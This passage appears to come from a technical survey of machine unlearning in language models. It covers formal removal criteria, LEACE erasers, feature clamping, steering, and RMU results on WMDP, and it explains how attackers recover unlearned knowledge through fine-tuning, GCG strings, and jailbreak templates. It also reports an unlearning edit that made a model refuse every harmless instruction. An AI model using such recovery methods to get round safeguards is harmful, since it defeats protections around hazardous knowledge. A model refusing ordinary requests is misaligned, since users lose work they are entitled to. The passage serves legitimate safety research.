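A model is elicitation-resistant if prompts, edits to its activations or limited fine-tuning do not bring the knowledge back. The condition that Deeb and Roger set for full removal, that the weights after unlearning must not depend on the answer, would rule out all such attempts. To state it exactly, let Y be the answer to a question, treated as a random quantity, and let θ be the weights after the original training. Since training data contains the answer, θ depends on Y. An unlearning process U fully removes the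 answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and a developer trained a model on that history and then made it unlearn the year. Someone with unlimited skill and computing power receives only the weights and tries to guess how the coin landed. The mutual information is zero if they can do no better than 50%, and one bit if they are always right.

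Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess from other knowledge. Dangerous capabilities may not meet that condition. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model may be able to rebuild them by combining harmless knowledge it has kept. The model could then still work out the procedure for a chemical synthesis after each listed fact about it had been removed.

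Nobody can rerun history with a different founding year, so Deeb and Roger replace many possible histories with many facts. The developer collects facts that do not help anyone guess one another and splits them at random into two sets, T and V. The developer unlearns both. An attacker receives the resulting weights and the facts in T, and tries to recover the facts in V. The best unlearning method, U*, is the one that solves

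U* = argmin_U max_Attack E[ Accuracy_V( Attack_T( U_{T∪V}(θ) ) ) ]

The developer unlearns T and V together, the attacker uses T to alter or query the model, and the tester measures accuracy on V. E averages the result over random splits. The maximum picks the most successful attack, and the minimum picks the unlearning method that best resists it. Since T doesn't help the attacker guess V, any accuracy above chance must come from what the weights still contain.

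High accuracy guarantees that information is present. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, make this link for probes with Fano's inequality, which relates a reader's error rate to mutual information. The form they give has no force for a label with two values, because it only says that the error rate is at least some number that is never above zero. A sharper form for two equally likely answers is

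I ≥ 1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and p is the error rate. An attacker who is right 89% of the time must have access to at least half a bit of the one bit in question.

Low accuracy is much weaker evidence, because the formula takes a maximum over all attacks and a real test covers only a few. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the supposedly unlearned facts by fine-tuning on T. If that had failed, another attack might still have succeeded. Barez and colleagues call for adversarial evaluation because an unlearning method that resists one attack may not resist another.

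### Random inputs and random histories

Guardedness and full removal both concern what someone can predict, but they differ in what is random. To test guardedness, the tester fixes the model and draws inputs at random, so the activations and the label both depend on the input. For full removal, the question is fixed and the answer varies. The weights vary with the answer, because a different answer would have meant different training data.

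A probe therefore cannot test for full removal, because the tester has only the model trained on the actual history. Running more texts through that model does not show what its weights would have been if the year had been 1949.

Like Deeb and Roger, Goel and colleagues compute a mutual information, but theirs is between a model's activations and a label for whether a text belongs to the forget set. The model is fixed and the texts vary, so their measure is closer to guardedness than to Deeb and Roger's definition. A high value may partly reflect ordinary differences between forget-set texts and other texts, which a retrained model's activations could also show.

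### Why no test implies another

Linear guardedness guarantees neither of the other conditions. An unmodified model satisfies it for a constant label such as "founded in 1948", because no linear classifier can do better than always predicting that label. Yet the model still gives the year when asked, while a model retrained without the fact could only guess.

Retrain equivalence also does not guarantee guardedness or elicitation resistance. If a single article about the World Health Organization is deleted, a model perfectly retrained without it still outputs 1948 as the organisation's founding year, and a linear probe can still identify from the model's activations which texts are about the organisation.

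Even if the retain set lacks the knowledge, matching the retrained model's predictions is not enough to show that the knowledge is gone. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. Copying had changed the bilingual model's outputs on Korean text but left something in its weights that helped it relearn the language. The same pattern appeared when the knowledge to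 remove was multiplication and division.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such gaps. The final part of a network can suppress an answer while the earlier layers still encode it, so the output and the internal representation can change separately. The stricter version of retrain equivalence, which compares distributions of weights, would rule out the leftover Korean but still permit any knowledge that the retain set supplies.

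Elicitation resistance does not guarantee the other conditions either. If a developer overwrote every weight with a random number, the new weights would carry no information about any answer, so I(U(θ); Y) would be zero. But the model would be useless and would match no retrained model. A probe could still detect which texts mention the World Health Organization, because even a random network turns different words into different activations. A test of removal therefore needs a separate check on what the model can still do. In their main comparison, Deeb and Roger considered only unlearning runs that reduced the model's accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%.

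| Test | What the tester needs | What passing shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear guardedness | Labelled inputs and the model's activations | No linear probe has a lower convex loss than a constant guess on those inputs | Non-linear readers, differences within subgroups, knowledge in the weights |
| Retrain equivalence | A retrained model, or a proof about the unlearning procedure | The forget set has no influence on whatever the tester compares, either predictions or weights | Knowledge that the retain set also supplies, and traces in the weights if the tester compares only predictions |
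| Elicitation resistance | The model, strong attacks, and held-out facts that nobody can guess | The attacks tried do not recover the knowledge; only I(U(θ); Y) = 0 would rule out every attack | Untried attacks, knowledge the model can rebuild from other facts, damage to other abilities |

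## Erasing a concept from activations while the model runs

Replacing every activation vector with zeros would make the class means equal, but it would also erase all other information in the vectors. *LEACE* gives the linear edit that equalises the means while minimising the average squared distance between the original and edited vectors. The engineer computes this edit from averages and covariances over a sample of labelled inputs, then applies it to each new activation vector as the model runs.

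### The eraser in two dimensions

The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ Π W (x − E[X])

Multiplying by W whitens the vectors, so that every direction has variance 1. Π keeps only the part of the whitened vector in directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The eraser subtracts the result from x. With k classes, the eraser removes at most k − 1 dimensions, however many dimensions the vector has.

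Take a vector with two entries, x₁ and x₂, and two equally likely classes with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Let the covariance matrix over all inputs be

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

The classes differ on average only in x₁, so the covariance with the label points along (1, 0). Whitening turns this direction into roughly (0.79, −0.21), which Π picks out. Multiplying the three matrices together gives

W⁺ΠW = [[1, −1/2], [0, 0]]

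The eraser therefore subtracts x₁ − x₂/2 from the first entry and leaves the second unchanged, so (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₂/2, x₂). Because x₂ averages zero in both classes, both class means become (0, 0).

Setting x₁ to zero would also equalise the means, but the average squared change to the vectors would be 2, compared with 1.5 for the eraser. The eraser changes them less because x₁ and x₂ tend to rise together, so it can replace x₁ with x₂/2, the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂.

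*LEACE* tests the method on biographies, using the last-layer activations of BERT, an early Google language model. After erasure, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance. A profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and its gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158. Guardedness allows this because it equalises the average vectors for all men and all women, while the gap compares men and women in the same profession.

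### Concept scrubbing

Concept scrubbing applies an eraser at every layer because later layers may recover an erased concept. The engineer fits the first eraser, runs the edited activations through the first layer, fits the second eraser on the output, and so on. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model might not work, because each edit changes the activations in every later layer.

An older method, INLP (iterative nullspace projection), damages activations too much to be used while the model runs. It trains a probe, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and probes could still beat a constant guess, whereas LEACE removed 17 dimensions. According to *LEACE*, applying INLP at several layers makes a model output gibberish.

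The main experiment erased parts of speech from three LLaMA models and four Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. The experimenters labelled the words with an automatic tagger, fitted the erasers on about 4 million tokens, and measured the loss on about 4 million others. They placed each eraser at the input to a layer, directly after the normalisation step that rescales the vector. One control erased the same number of randomly chosen directions. Another control used SAL, a method that ignores correlations between entries and would set x₁ to zero in the two-dimensional example. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last row gives the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequency, ignoring context.

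| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequency only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

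The paper concludes that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, and that SAL would have exaggerated this reliance. LEACE may exaggerate it too. A model that had lost only the difference between nouns and verbs should still be able to use how common each token is, but three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse after scrubbing than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Some of the drop in performance probably comes from giving the layers vectors unlike any they received in training. The random control cannot rule this out, because a few random directions contain little of the information the model uses.

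### What the eraser leaves in place

Scrubbing leaves the weights alone, so switching the erasers off restores the original model. But an engineer can also merge an eraser into the weights. Suppose the next step in the layer multiplies its input by a matrix A and adds a constant c. If the eraser is r(x) = Px + b, where b = E[X] − P · E[X], then

A(Px + b) + c = (AP)x + (Ab + c)

Replacing A with AP, and c with Ab + c, gives the same output without a separate erasure step. This works only if there is nothing non-linear between the eraser and the matrix. The erasers in the part-of-speech experiment meet that condition because they come after normalisation. If several matrices take the same input, the engineer has to change each of them. In the two-dimensional example, a row (a₁, a₂) of A becomes (0, a₁/2 + a₂), so the layer uses the guess of x₁ from x₂ in place of x₁ itself.

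P discards a dimension, so nobody can work out A from AP alone. But the earlier layers are unchanged and still produce x with class means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A probe on x can read the label as easily as before, and further training of AP could restore the layer's access to x₁. In LLaMA and Pythia, each layer reads a normalised copy of a running vector and adds its output to the original. The eraser edits only the copy, so the concept stays in the running vector and every later layer needs its own eraser. The same limits apply to facts. If an earlier layer has retrieved the year 1948 from its weights, merging an eraser into a later layer does not change those weights.

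Researchers have used related projections to make classifiers forget whole classes. *Unmerge* (2026) describes a method by Kodge and colleagues that finds the directions a class occupies in each layer's activations and changes the weights to suppress them. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) removes a class from image and audio classifiers by projecting out one direction as the model runs. It then fine-tunes the last layers so that the result is more than "mere output masking". *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) fits a small projection matrix to the output of a frozen model for each deletion request, and claims no certified guarantee.

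### When erasing a direction changes the answer

Even while an eraser is running, the model may give the same answer as before. *InstantForget* (2026) states the exact condition for classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model choose an attacker's preferred class. Let h be the activation vector just before the final scores, w the weights that compute the chosen answer's score, and m that answer's lead over the runner-up. Projecting out a direction u of length 1 lowers the answer's score by

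(h · u)(u · w)

The projection may also raise the best rival's score. The prediction changes only if the drop in the answer's score and the rise in the rival's together exceed the margin m. If the answer leads by 5 points, loses 2, and its best rival gains 1, the answer still leads by 2. An engineer can therefore find a direction that clearly marks the trigger, remove that direction completely, and leave the prediction unchanged.

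Most methods that aim to remove knowledge push the activations further than a projection would. They usually act only on certain inputs, because pushing this far on every input would damage the model's other abilities.

### Clamping features on biology questions

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, most of them close to zero, and then reconstructs the vector from the list. Many features respond to a recognisable subject. The researchers looked in the seventh layer of Google's 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model for features that were often active on WMDP's hazardous biology papers but hardly ever on its harmless ones.

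They compared two edits against RMU. Clamp Prime sets a selected feature to −300 whenever it becomes active. When any of ten features becomes active, Refusal Clamp sets a separate feature, labelled as related to refusal, to −500.

| | WMDP biology | MMLU subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

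Refusal Clamp lowers the biology score almost to chance, but it also lowers the score on the harmless subjects by 3.6 points. It scores 0.823 on the paper's combined measure, against 0.807 for RMU, a difference that could be noise because the MMLU subset has only a few hundred questions. How the edit works is also unclear. If the feature's label is right, setting it to a large negative value should make the model less likely to refuse. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the edited model with an optimised string of extra text, it produced gibberish, which suggests that the edit disrupts the model's calculation instead of removing biology from it. They ran this attack on one question and called for stronger tests. They also acknowledge that the method suits only models with closed weights, because an attacker with the weights can easily remove the edit.

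### Steering around invented people and cybersecurity

Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change what the model does. In *MLLMEraser*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied it to models that answer questions about images. Their vector points from activations on harmful requests that the model answered towards activations on harmful requests that it refused. They used jailbreak prompts and subtly altered images to elicit the answers. They then fitted a matrix that maps activations on forget-set questions to this vector and activations on retain-set questions to approximately zero, so that the model is steered only on forget-set questions.

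Ding and colleagues tested the method on profiles of invented people. In Qwen 2.5-VL, which has 7 billion weights, accuracy on classification questions about the people it was meant to forget fell from 67.2% to 19.2%, while accuracy on the retained people fell only from 66.2% to 65.9%. With reworded questions and altered images of the forgotten people, accuracy fell only to 38.4%, so the effect seems to carry over only partly to new versions of a question. When they applied the same vector to every input, accuracy on the retained people fell to 13.3%, and accuracy on real celebrities fell from 78.3% to 4.1%.

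Pushing a model towards refusal can also leave its ability to pick the right answer mostly intact. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small trained addition to the late-layer weights of the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 cut compliance with hazardous requests by 91.4%, but lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper concludes that the edit mainly steers the model towards refusal and does not erase the underlying facts.

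In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) tried to change the model's probabilities without producing a refusal. Their method, GUARD-IT, groups the forget-set texts by meaning and stores an average activation vector for each group, minus the part that points in the average direction of the retain set. A separate small model compares each query with the groups. If the query is close enough to a group, GUARD-IT turns the activations away from that group's vector without changing their length. Other queries run through the unedited model.

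On Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, GUARD-IT lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and MMLU by less than a point. RMU, which requires training the model, reached 28.2% and lost 1.4 points on MMLU. To separate the effect of the turn from that of the selection, another experiment replaced the turn with an instruction to refuse. On TOFU, the correct answers then stayed nearly as probable as before. The forgetting score, which is higher when more is forgotten, was 0.13 with the instruction and 0.68 with the turn.

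GUARD-IT can pass TOFU's test of retrain equivalence. A model passes if its scores on the forget set do not differ significantly (p > 0.05) from those of a model that never saw that set. The smallest Llama model passed with two authors to forget (p = 0.77) but failed with ten (p = 0.0014), partly because a larger sample makes differences easier to detect. Passing does not show that the knowledge was removed, because the content stays in the parameters, as Turani and colleagues state.

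The selection step is a weak point. It recognised 86% of the forget-set questions, and 74% when the experimenters wrapped them in jailbreak templates. The questions it missed went to the original model. GUARD-IT also makes forgotten texts look less familiar to the model than texts it was never trained on. An attacker who knew this could tell a forgotten text from an unseen one about 75% of the time in four of five attacks.

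### Linear erasers as unlearning baselines

No published experiment appears to have applied INLP or LEACE to a language model and then tested its remaining knowledge on WMDP or TOFU. *LEACE* left tests on concepts much narrower than parts of speech to future work. The closest comparison is in *C²U in RAG* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested document search. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents related to a query and gives both the query and the documents to a language model. The search turns the query and every document into vectors and ranks the documents by how well their vectors match the query's. *C²U in RAG* used INLP and LEACE as baselines for suppressing documents about an unwanted concept, on five datasets with four search models.

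Before any edit, 94.7% of the queries about an unwanted concept found at least one matching document among the top five results. INLP lowered this share by 5.7 percentage points and LEACE by 9.1. Most of LEACE's average drop came from Amazon reviews, where the concept was whether a review was positive or negative and the share fell by 36.6 points. On the other four datasets, it fell by 1.0 to 4.9 points. For sensitive topics in TOFU's questions, the share started at 84.4%, and INLP lowered it by 6.4 points and LEACE by 4.9.

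Both erasers also increased the share of other queries with an unwanted document in the top five, by 11.9 points with INLP and 6.4 with LEACE. A likely reason is that a linear eraser removes a direction whether a query points along it or against it. This stops queries about the concept from pointing towards the unwanted documents, but it also stops unrelated queries from pointing away from them. Duan and colleagues propose a small, one-sided change to the query instead. It lowered the share by only 4.3 points among queries about the concept, but it also lowered the share among the other queries, by 5.7 points.

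## Misdirecting a model's representations of a topic

Representation misdirection trains a model's weights so that it produces useless activations on forget-set text and roughly its original activations on other text. The disturbance is similar to that of a steering method such as GUARD-IT, but it is built into the weights, so it doesn't depend on extra software that someone can switch off. Li and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 together with the WMDP benchmark, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still lists their method, RMU, among the most widely used in unlearning.

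### From a meaningful direction to a random one

The first version, CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), used a direction meant to represent being a novice rather than an expert. Li and colleagues recorded the model's activations on a prompt that cast it as a novice in a subject, such as "malware analysis" or "reverse engineering," and subtracted its activations on a prompt that cast it as an expert. Fine-tuning then pushed activations on forget-set text in this direction while keeping activations on retain-set text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model.

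A later version of the same paper replaced CUT with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). By then, Li and colleagues thought that the direction of the activations mattered less than their length. Later layers process activations poorly when those from an early layer become very long, and a random vector can lengthen them just as well as a meaningful one.

To run RMU, a developer freezes a copy of the model, picks a layer ℓ, and draws a vector u whose entries are random numbers between 0 and 1, rescaled to give it length 1. The same u serves throughout training. Let h(t) be the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and h₀(t) the frozen copy's activation for the same token. The two losses are

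L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c · u‖² over forget-set tokens

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain-set tokens

and training minimises L_forget + α · L_retain. The number c sets the length of the target, and α sets how heavily training penalises changes on retain-set text. Neither loss depends on which words the model predicts, so the developer needs example texts but no questions or answers.

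Training changes only layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ, and within them only the feed-forward parts, where Li and colleagues believed the knowledge was stored. For Zephyr, they set c = 6.5, α = 1200 and ℓ = 7, which left the weights of 29 of the model's 32 layers unchanged. To remove knowledge of both biology and cybersecurity, they alternated updates between the two subjects. The settings vary widely between models. For Gemma 2, Khoriaty and colleagues used layer 3, with c = 400 and α = 300.

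The forget loss has two effects, which become visible when h is split into its part along u and the remainder, h⊥:

‖h − c · u‖² = (h · u − c)² + ‖h⊥‖²

The first term pushes the part along u towards c. The second pulls everything else towards zero, including whatever distinguishes one fact from another. If the loss reached exactly zero, every forget-set token would have the same activation at layer ℓ, so no probe, linear or non-linear, could read anything from it. On that text, the model would satisfy a much stronger condition than linear guardedness.

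In practice, training doesn't reduce RMU's forget loss to zero. *Forget What Comes Next* proves that this loss, multiplied by some constants, is an upper limit on the statistical dependence between the activations and the next token. But one of the constants is the number of entries in the activation vector, which runs into the thousands, so a small nonzero loss guarantees little. The limit also applies only to the forget-set text on which the developer computes the loss.

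*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) reports that RMU models are highly sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, the activations for all later tokens are distorted as well. The model may therefore respond with gibberish to a question that mentions a dangerous virus, even if the rest of the question is harmless.

### What CUT and RMU achieved in 2024

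For biology, the forget set included the research papers from which specialists had written the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues collected passages from the code-sharing site GitHub and kept those that another language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive content. Neither forget set included the questions themselves, but the shared source papers make biology an easier test than removing related knowledge that no document in the forget set covers. Li and colleagues left chemistry out because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

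The table shows the results for Zephyr. The starting scores differ between the paper's two versions, probably because the benchmark and scoring software changed in between. Virology and computer security are subjects within MMLU.

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before CUT | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 52.4% | 63% |
| After CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 22.9% | 50% |
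| Before RMU | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 52.4% | 65% |
| After RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 25.9% | 45% |

Both methods brought scores on the hazardous subjects close to chance and lowered MMLU by about one point. The random vector did roughly as well as the meaningful one, which fits the idea that the vector's length matters more than its direction. RMU gave similar results on two larger models. On Yi, with 34 billion weights, the biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7% and MMLU from 72.6% to 70.6%.

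Three older unlearning methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr. The best of them lowered the biology score only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by seven points. Another reduced the conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00, whereas RMU reduced it to 7.10. The older methods were fairly weak baselines, because two of the three came from image classification and Li and colleagues had to adapt them to text.

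The MMLU average obscures the damage to virology, which is only one of its 57 subjects. Virology scores fell to chance under both methods, even though MMLU tests introductory virology and not how to make weapons. Scores in more distant subjects fell less. After CUT, college biology was down by less than a point, and WMDP chemistry, which was not targeted for unlearning, fell only from 44.2% to 40.5%.

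The choice of retain set probably explains part of this. Li and colleagues had gathered papers on harmless biology to use as the retain set, but switched to Wikipedia articles because RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. Similar text could teach the model the unwanted subject again. Khoriaty and colleagues also used Wikipedia, and suspect that it may have led their RMU models to treat biology in general as the subject to disrupt.

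How much removing a subject harms a model's other knowledge also depends on which subjects are related to it. In further tests on Zephyr, Li and colleagues applied CUT to whole fields within MMLU. Removing physics lowered the physics score from 38.8% to 22.2% and left the mathematics score almost unchanged. Removing international and professional law lowered the jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 32.4% and the overall MMLU score by nearly eight points.

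WMDP excludes the most sensitive material, so a model could fail its questions and still know more dangerous material. Li and colleagues checked this with a private set of especially hazardous biology questions. The model's accuracy on the private set was similar to its accuracy on WMDP, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that unlearning affects more than the published questions, though both sets measure only what the model answers.

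### Probes at every layer

To check for knowledge that the models' answers might not show, Li and colleagues ran their four-way linear probes on the unlearned models. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer in both subjects. The researchers concluded that RMU alters the model in a way that prevents recall, rather than only masking the information.

The result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. Training does not change the layers below ℓ−2, so their activations are identical to the original model's. A probe that fails on them would also have failed before unlearning, presumably because a network has not yet matched the question to an option that early. Only the later layers can provide evidence of a change. The probes there predicted the answer letter, and a model can stop encoding the letter while still retaining the fact. If RMU adds a large offset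 to the activations, small differences that encode the answer may also remain but be too faint for a probe to detect.

Li and colleagues raised a similar doubt themselves. They wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because training changed only three layers. Any hazardous knowledge in the weights of the other layers remains, and they found that fine-tuning brought cybersecurity scores back.

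They also attacked Yi with GCG, a program that searches for extra text that makes a model begin its reply with a chosen phrase. On one biology question and one cybersecurity question, GCG got the original model to answer in under 50 steps, but the unlearned models still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. Two questions and one kind of attack don't establish much, and attackers have since recovered answers from RMU models without retraining them.

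### Changing the length, the entries or the direction of the target

A fixed c causes trouble in deeper layers, where activations tend to be longer and the same c is therefore a relatively weaker push. Atil and colleagues describe the remedy in Adaptive RMU, a 2024 variant that adjusts c to the length of the forget-set activation. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives its target as

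β · ‖h₀(t)‖ · u

With β = 5, a token's target has length 50 if its original activation has length 10, and length 200 if its original activation has length 40. The variant was soon used on more than hazardous knowledge. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) applied it in a research competition to OLMo, an open language model that had memorised a set of documents through fine-tuning.

RMU and Adaptive RMU push on every entry of the activation vector, including entries that harmless text also needs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, tried to push more selectively. Their method, SRMU, averages activations separately over forget-set and retain-set text, then uses these averages to give each entry an importance between 0 and 1. In one version, an entry's importance is high when its forget-set average is large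 compared with its retain-set average. The target for each entry is its importance times a constant, with a randomly chosen sign.

An entry with importance zero has a target of zero, so on forget-set text the loss pulls that entry towards zero instead of leaving it unchanged. The method is therefore "selective" only in that the importance map controls where the large values go.

Chen and colleagues reran all three methods on Zephyr, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. The original model averaged 54.7% on the two WMDP subjects and scored 58.5% on MMLU.

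| | WMDP average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.4% | 56.9% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.0% | 55.0% |
| SRMU | 27.2% | 57.1% |

SRMU has the best MMLU score, but it beats RMU by only 0.2 points, and Adaptive RMU produces more forgetting. The main evidence for SRMU comes from a harder setting, in which the retain set comes from the same field as the forget set. The two sets then share about 21% of single words in biology and 28% in cybersecurity. Chen and colleagues report that SRMU still works in this setting, while the older methods collapse.

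Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, went back to directions with a meaning. They trained a probe to tell two kinds of prompt apart, such as true and false answers, and used the probe's weights, rescaled to length 1, as a concept vector λ. Their main method, RAd, has the target

h₀(t) + c · λ

Unlike RMU's target, this one includes the original activation. The model learns to add something to its activation for a forget-set token, whereas RMU's loss trains it to replace the activation.

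Almost any direction suppressed the hazardous knowledge. On Zephyr, RAd lowered the WMDP average from 54.4% to 25.6% with a random vector and to 28.2% with a vector for truthfulness. The choice of vector did affect the model's answers to prompts unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. The truthfulness vector raised accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%, while the random vector left it about the same.

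The most drastic side effect came from a refusal vector. The original Llama 3 refused 3.8% of a set of harmless instructions. After unlearning with the refusal vector, it refused all of them, although its MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points. The retain set was again Wikipedia text, which is very different from a user's request, so the retain loss probably did little to preserve how the model responds to ordinary requests. A developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU would have missed the increase in refusals.

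Dang and colleagues also tested whether the vector has to stay fixed. When they drew a new random vector at each step, the WMDP score fell only to 53.1%, and the activations on WMDP text stayed almost parallel to the original ones (a cosine of 0.98, against 0.11 with a fixed vector). This happens because the single response that minimizes squared error across many targets is their average, and the random vectors average to zero, leaving h₀(t).

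Adding the concept vector while the model ran, without any training, did not work as unlearning. WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. Training therefore seems necessary to confine the vector's effect to the topic. But Dang and colleagues do not claim that their methods remove the knowledge from the weights, and they acknowledge that the methods may be no more than "superficial masking".

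### A toy memory

A memory small enough to work out by hand, with made-up numbers, shows how additive misdirection can make a probe fail while the answers stay in the weights.

The memory is a single matrix M that turns a question, given as a vector called a key, into an answer vector. Each question on the forget topic has the key

k_i = (d + a_i)/√2

where d is a direction that all questions on the topic share and a_i is particular to question i. A question that the developer wants to keep has the key g. The vectors d, g and all the a_i have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so are the answers: v_i for the forget topic and w for the retained question. Let

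M = Σ √2 · v_i a_iᵀ + w gᵀ

A term such as v_i a_iᵀ multiplies v_i by the dot product of a_i with the key. For k_i that dot product is 1/√2, so the memory returns v_i. For g it returns w.

Misdirection adds the term √2 · c · u dᵀ, where u has length 1 and is at right angles to every answer. The key k_i contains d and the key g does not, so the memory now returns

v_i + c · u for a question on the forget topic

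w for the retained question

The new term works as a topic detector with a large output, and the terms that store the answers are exactly as before.

Now let c = 100, and let the next layer rescale its input to length 1, as layers in language models roughly do. The answer shrinks to a length of about 0.01, while the part along u has a length of almost 1. Suppose other differences between inputs then add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. The best probe for telling v₁ from v₂ projects the result onto the line between them, where the two answers lie 0.007 on either side of the midpoint. The probe is then right about 53% of the time, and a tester would probably report that it does no better than chance.

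If the tester removes the part along u before the rescaling, v_i keeps its full length of 1. The two answers then lie 0.71 on either side of the midpoint, or seven standard deviations, and the probe is right almost every time. Removing u after the noise comes in doesn't help, because the noise has already swamped the answer.

Fine-tuning also exposes the stored answers. Suppose that someone trains the misdirected memory by gradient descent on n of the forgotten facts until it returns their answers exactly. The error on each of them is the same, c · u, and training ends up adding

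−(2c/(n + 1)) · u (k₁ + … + k_n)ᵀ

Any two different keys on the topic have a dot product of 1/2, because both contain d. A trained key's dot product with the sum of the n trained keys is 1 + (n − 1)/2, or (n + 1)/2, which cancels the offset. For an untrained key it is n/2, which cancels all but c/(n + 1) of the offset. After training on four facts, the memory returns v_m + 20u for an untrained question m. The table shows the results of the same noisy probe on pairs of untrained facts.

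| Facts trained | Offset left on an untrained fact | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 53% |
| 4 | 20 | 64% |
| 9 | 10 | 76% |
| 24 | 4 | 96% |
| 99 | 1 | almost 100% |

The answer v_m did not appear in the training data, so it must have come from M. Had the developer deleted the terms v_i a_iᵀ for the forget topic instead, the same training would have produced a different result. For an untrained question, the memory would return

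(v₁ + … + v_n)/(n + 1)

After training on four facts, the result contains a fifth of each trained answer and none of v_m. Training on more facts would only change the blend. Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts relies on the same contrast.

All of this assumes that misdirection leaves the answer component in place. A loss with an additive target, such as h₀(t) + c · λ, trains the model to keep that component. The target in RMU's own loss is c · u alone. Chen and colleagues describe RMU as adding c · u to the original activation, but the loss in Li and colleagues' paper contains no such sum. If training drove that loss to zero, v_i would vanish from the output for every fact in the forget set.

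The toy memory can keep its answers even when trained with RMU's loss. All N facts in the forget set share the same offset, so every example trains it, whereas each answer must be erased separately. Under gradient descent, the memory learns the offset N + 1 times as fast as it loses the differences between answers. With 99 facts, and steps that each halve the remaining error in the offset, ten steps bring the offset to 99.9 out of 100 and leave the differences between answers at 95% of their original size. Even if training runs to the end, a related fact omitted from the forget set keeps its full answer, alongside an offset of 99u and a faint trace of the erased answers.

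These rates and percentages do not apply to Zephyr, because a language model has many layers and its topics do not share a single direction. How much of the answer remains in Zephyr depends on how far training lowers the loss and how well the forget set covers the topic.

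## When a probe and the model's behaviour disagree

The toy memory shows how misdirection could leave answers in a model's weights, but it doesn't show that RMU left them in Zephyr's. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* tested the published RMU version of Zephyr, along with two versions trained for comparison. One had unlearned hazardous biology through NPO, the gentler relative of gradient ascent. The other had learned to refuse questions about it through DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model to make one reply to a prompt more likely (here, a refusal) and another less likely (here, the correct answer). Developers use refusal training to change a model's behaviour and don't expect it to remove knowledge, so the refusal-trained version shows what suppression alone looks like.

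### Recovering answers by removing directions

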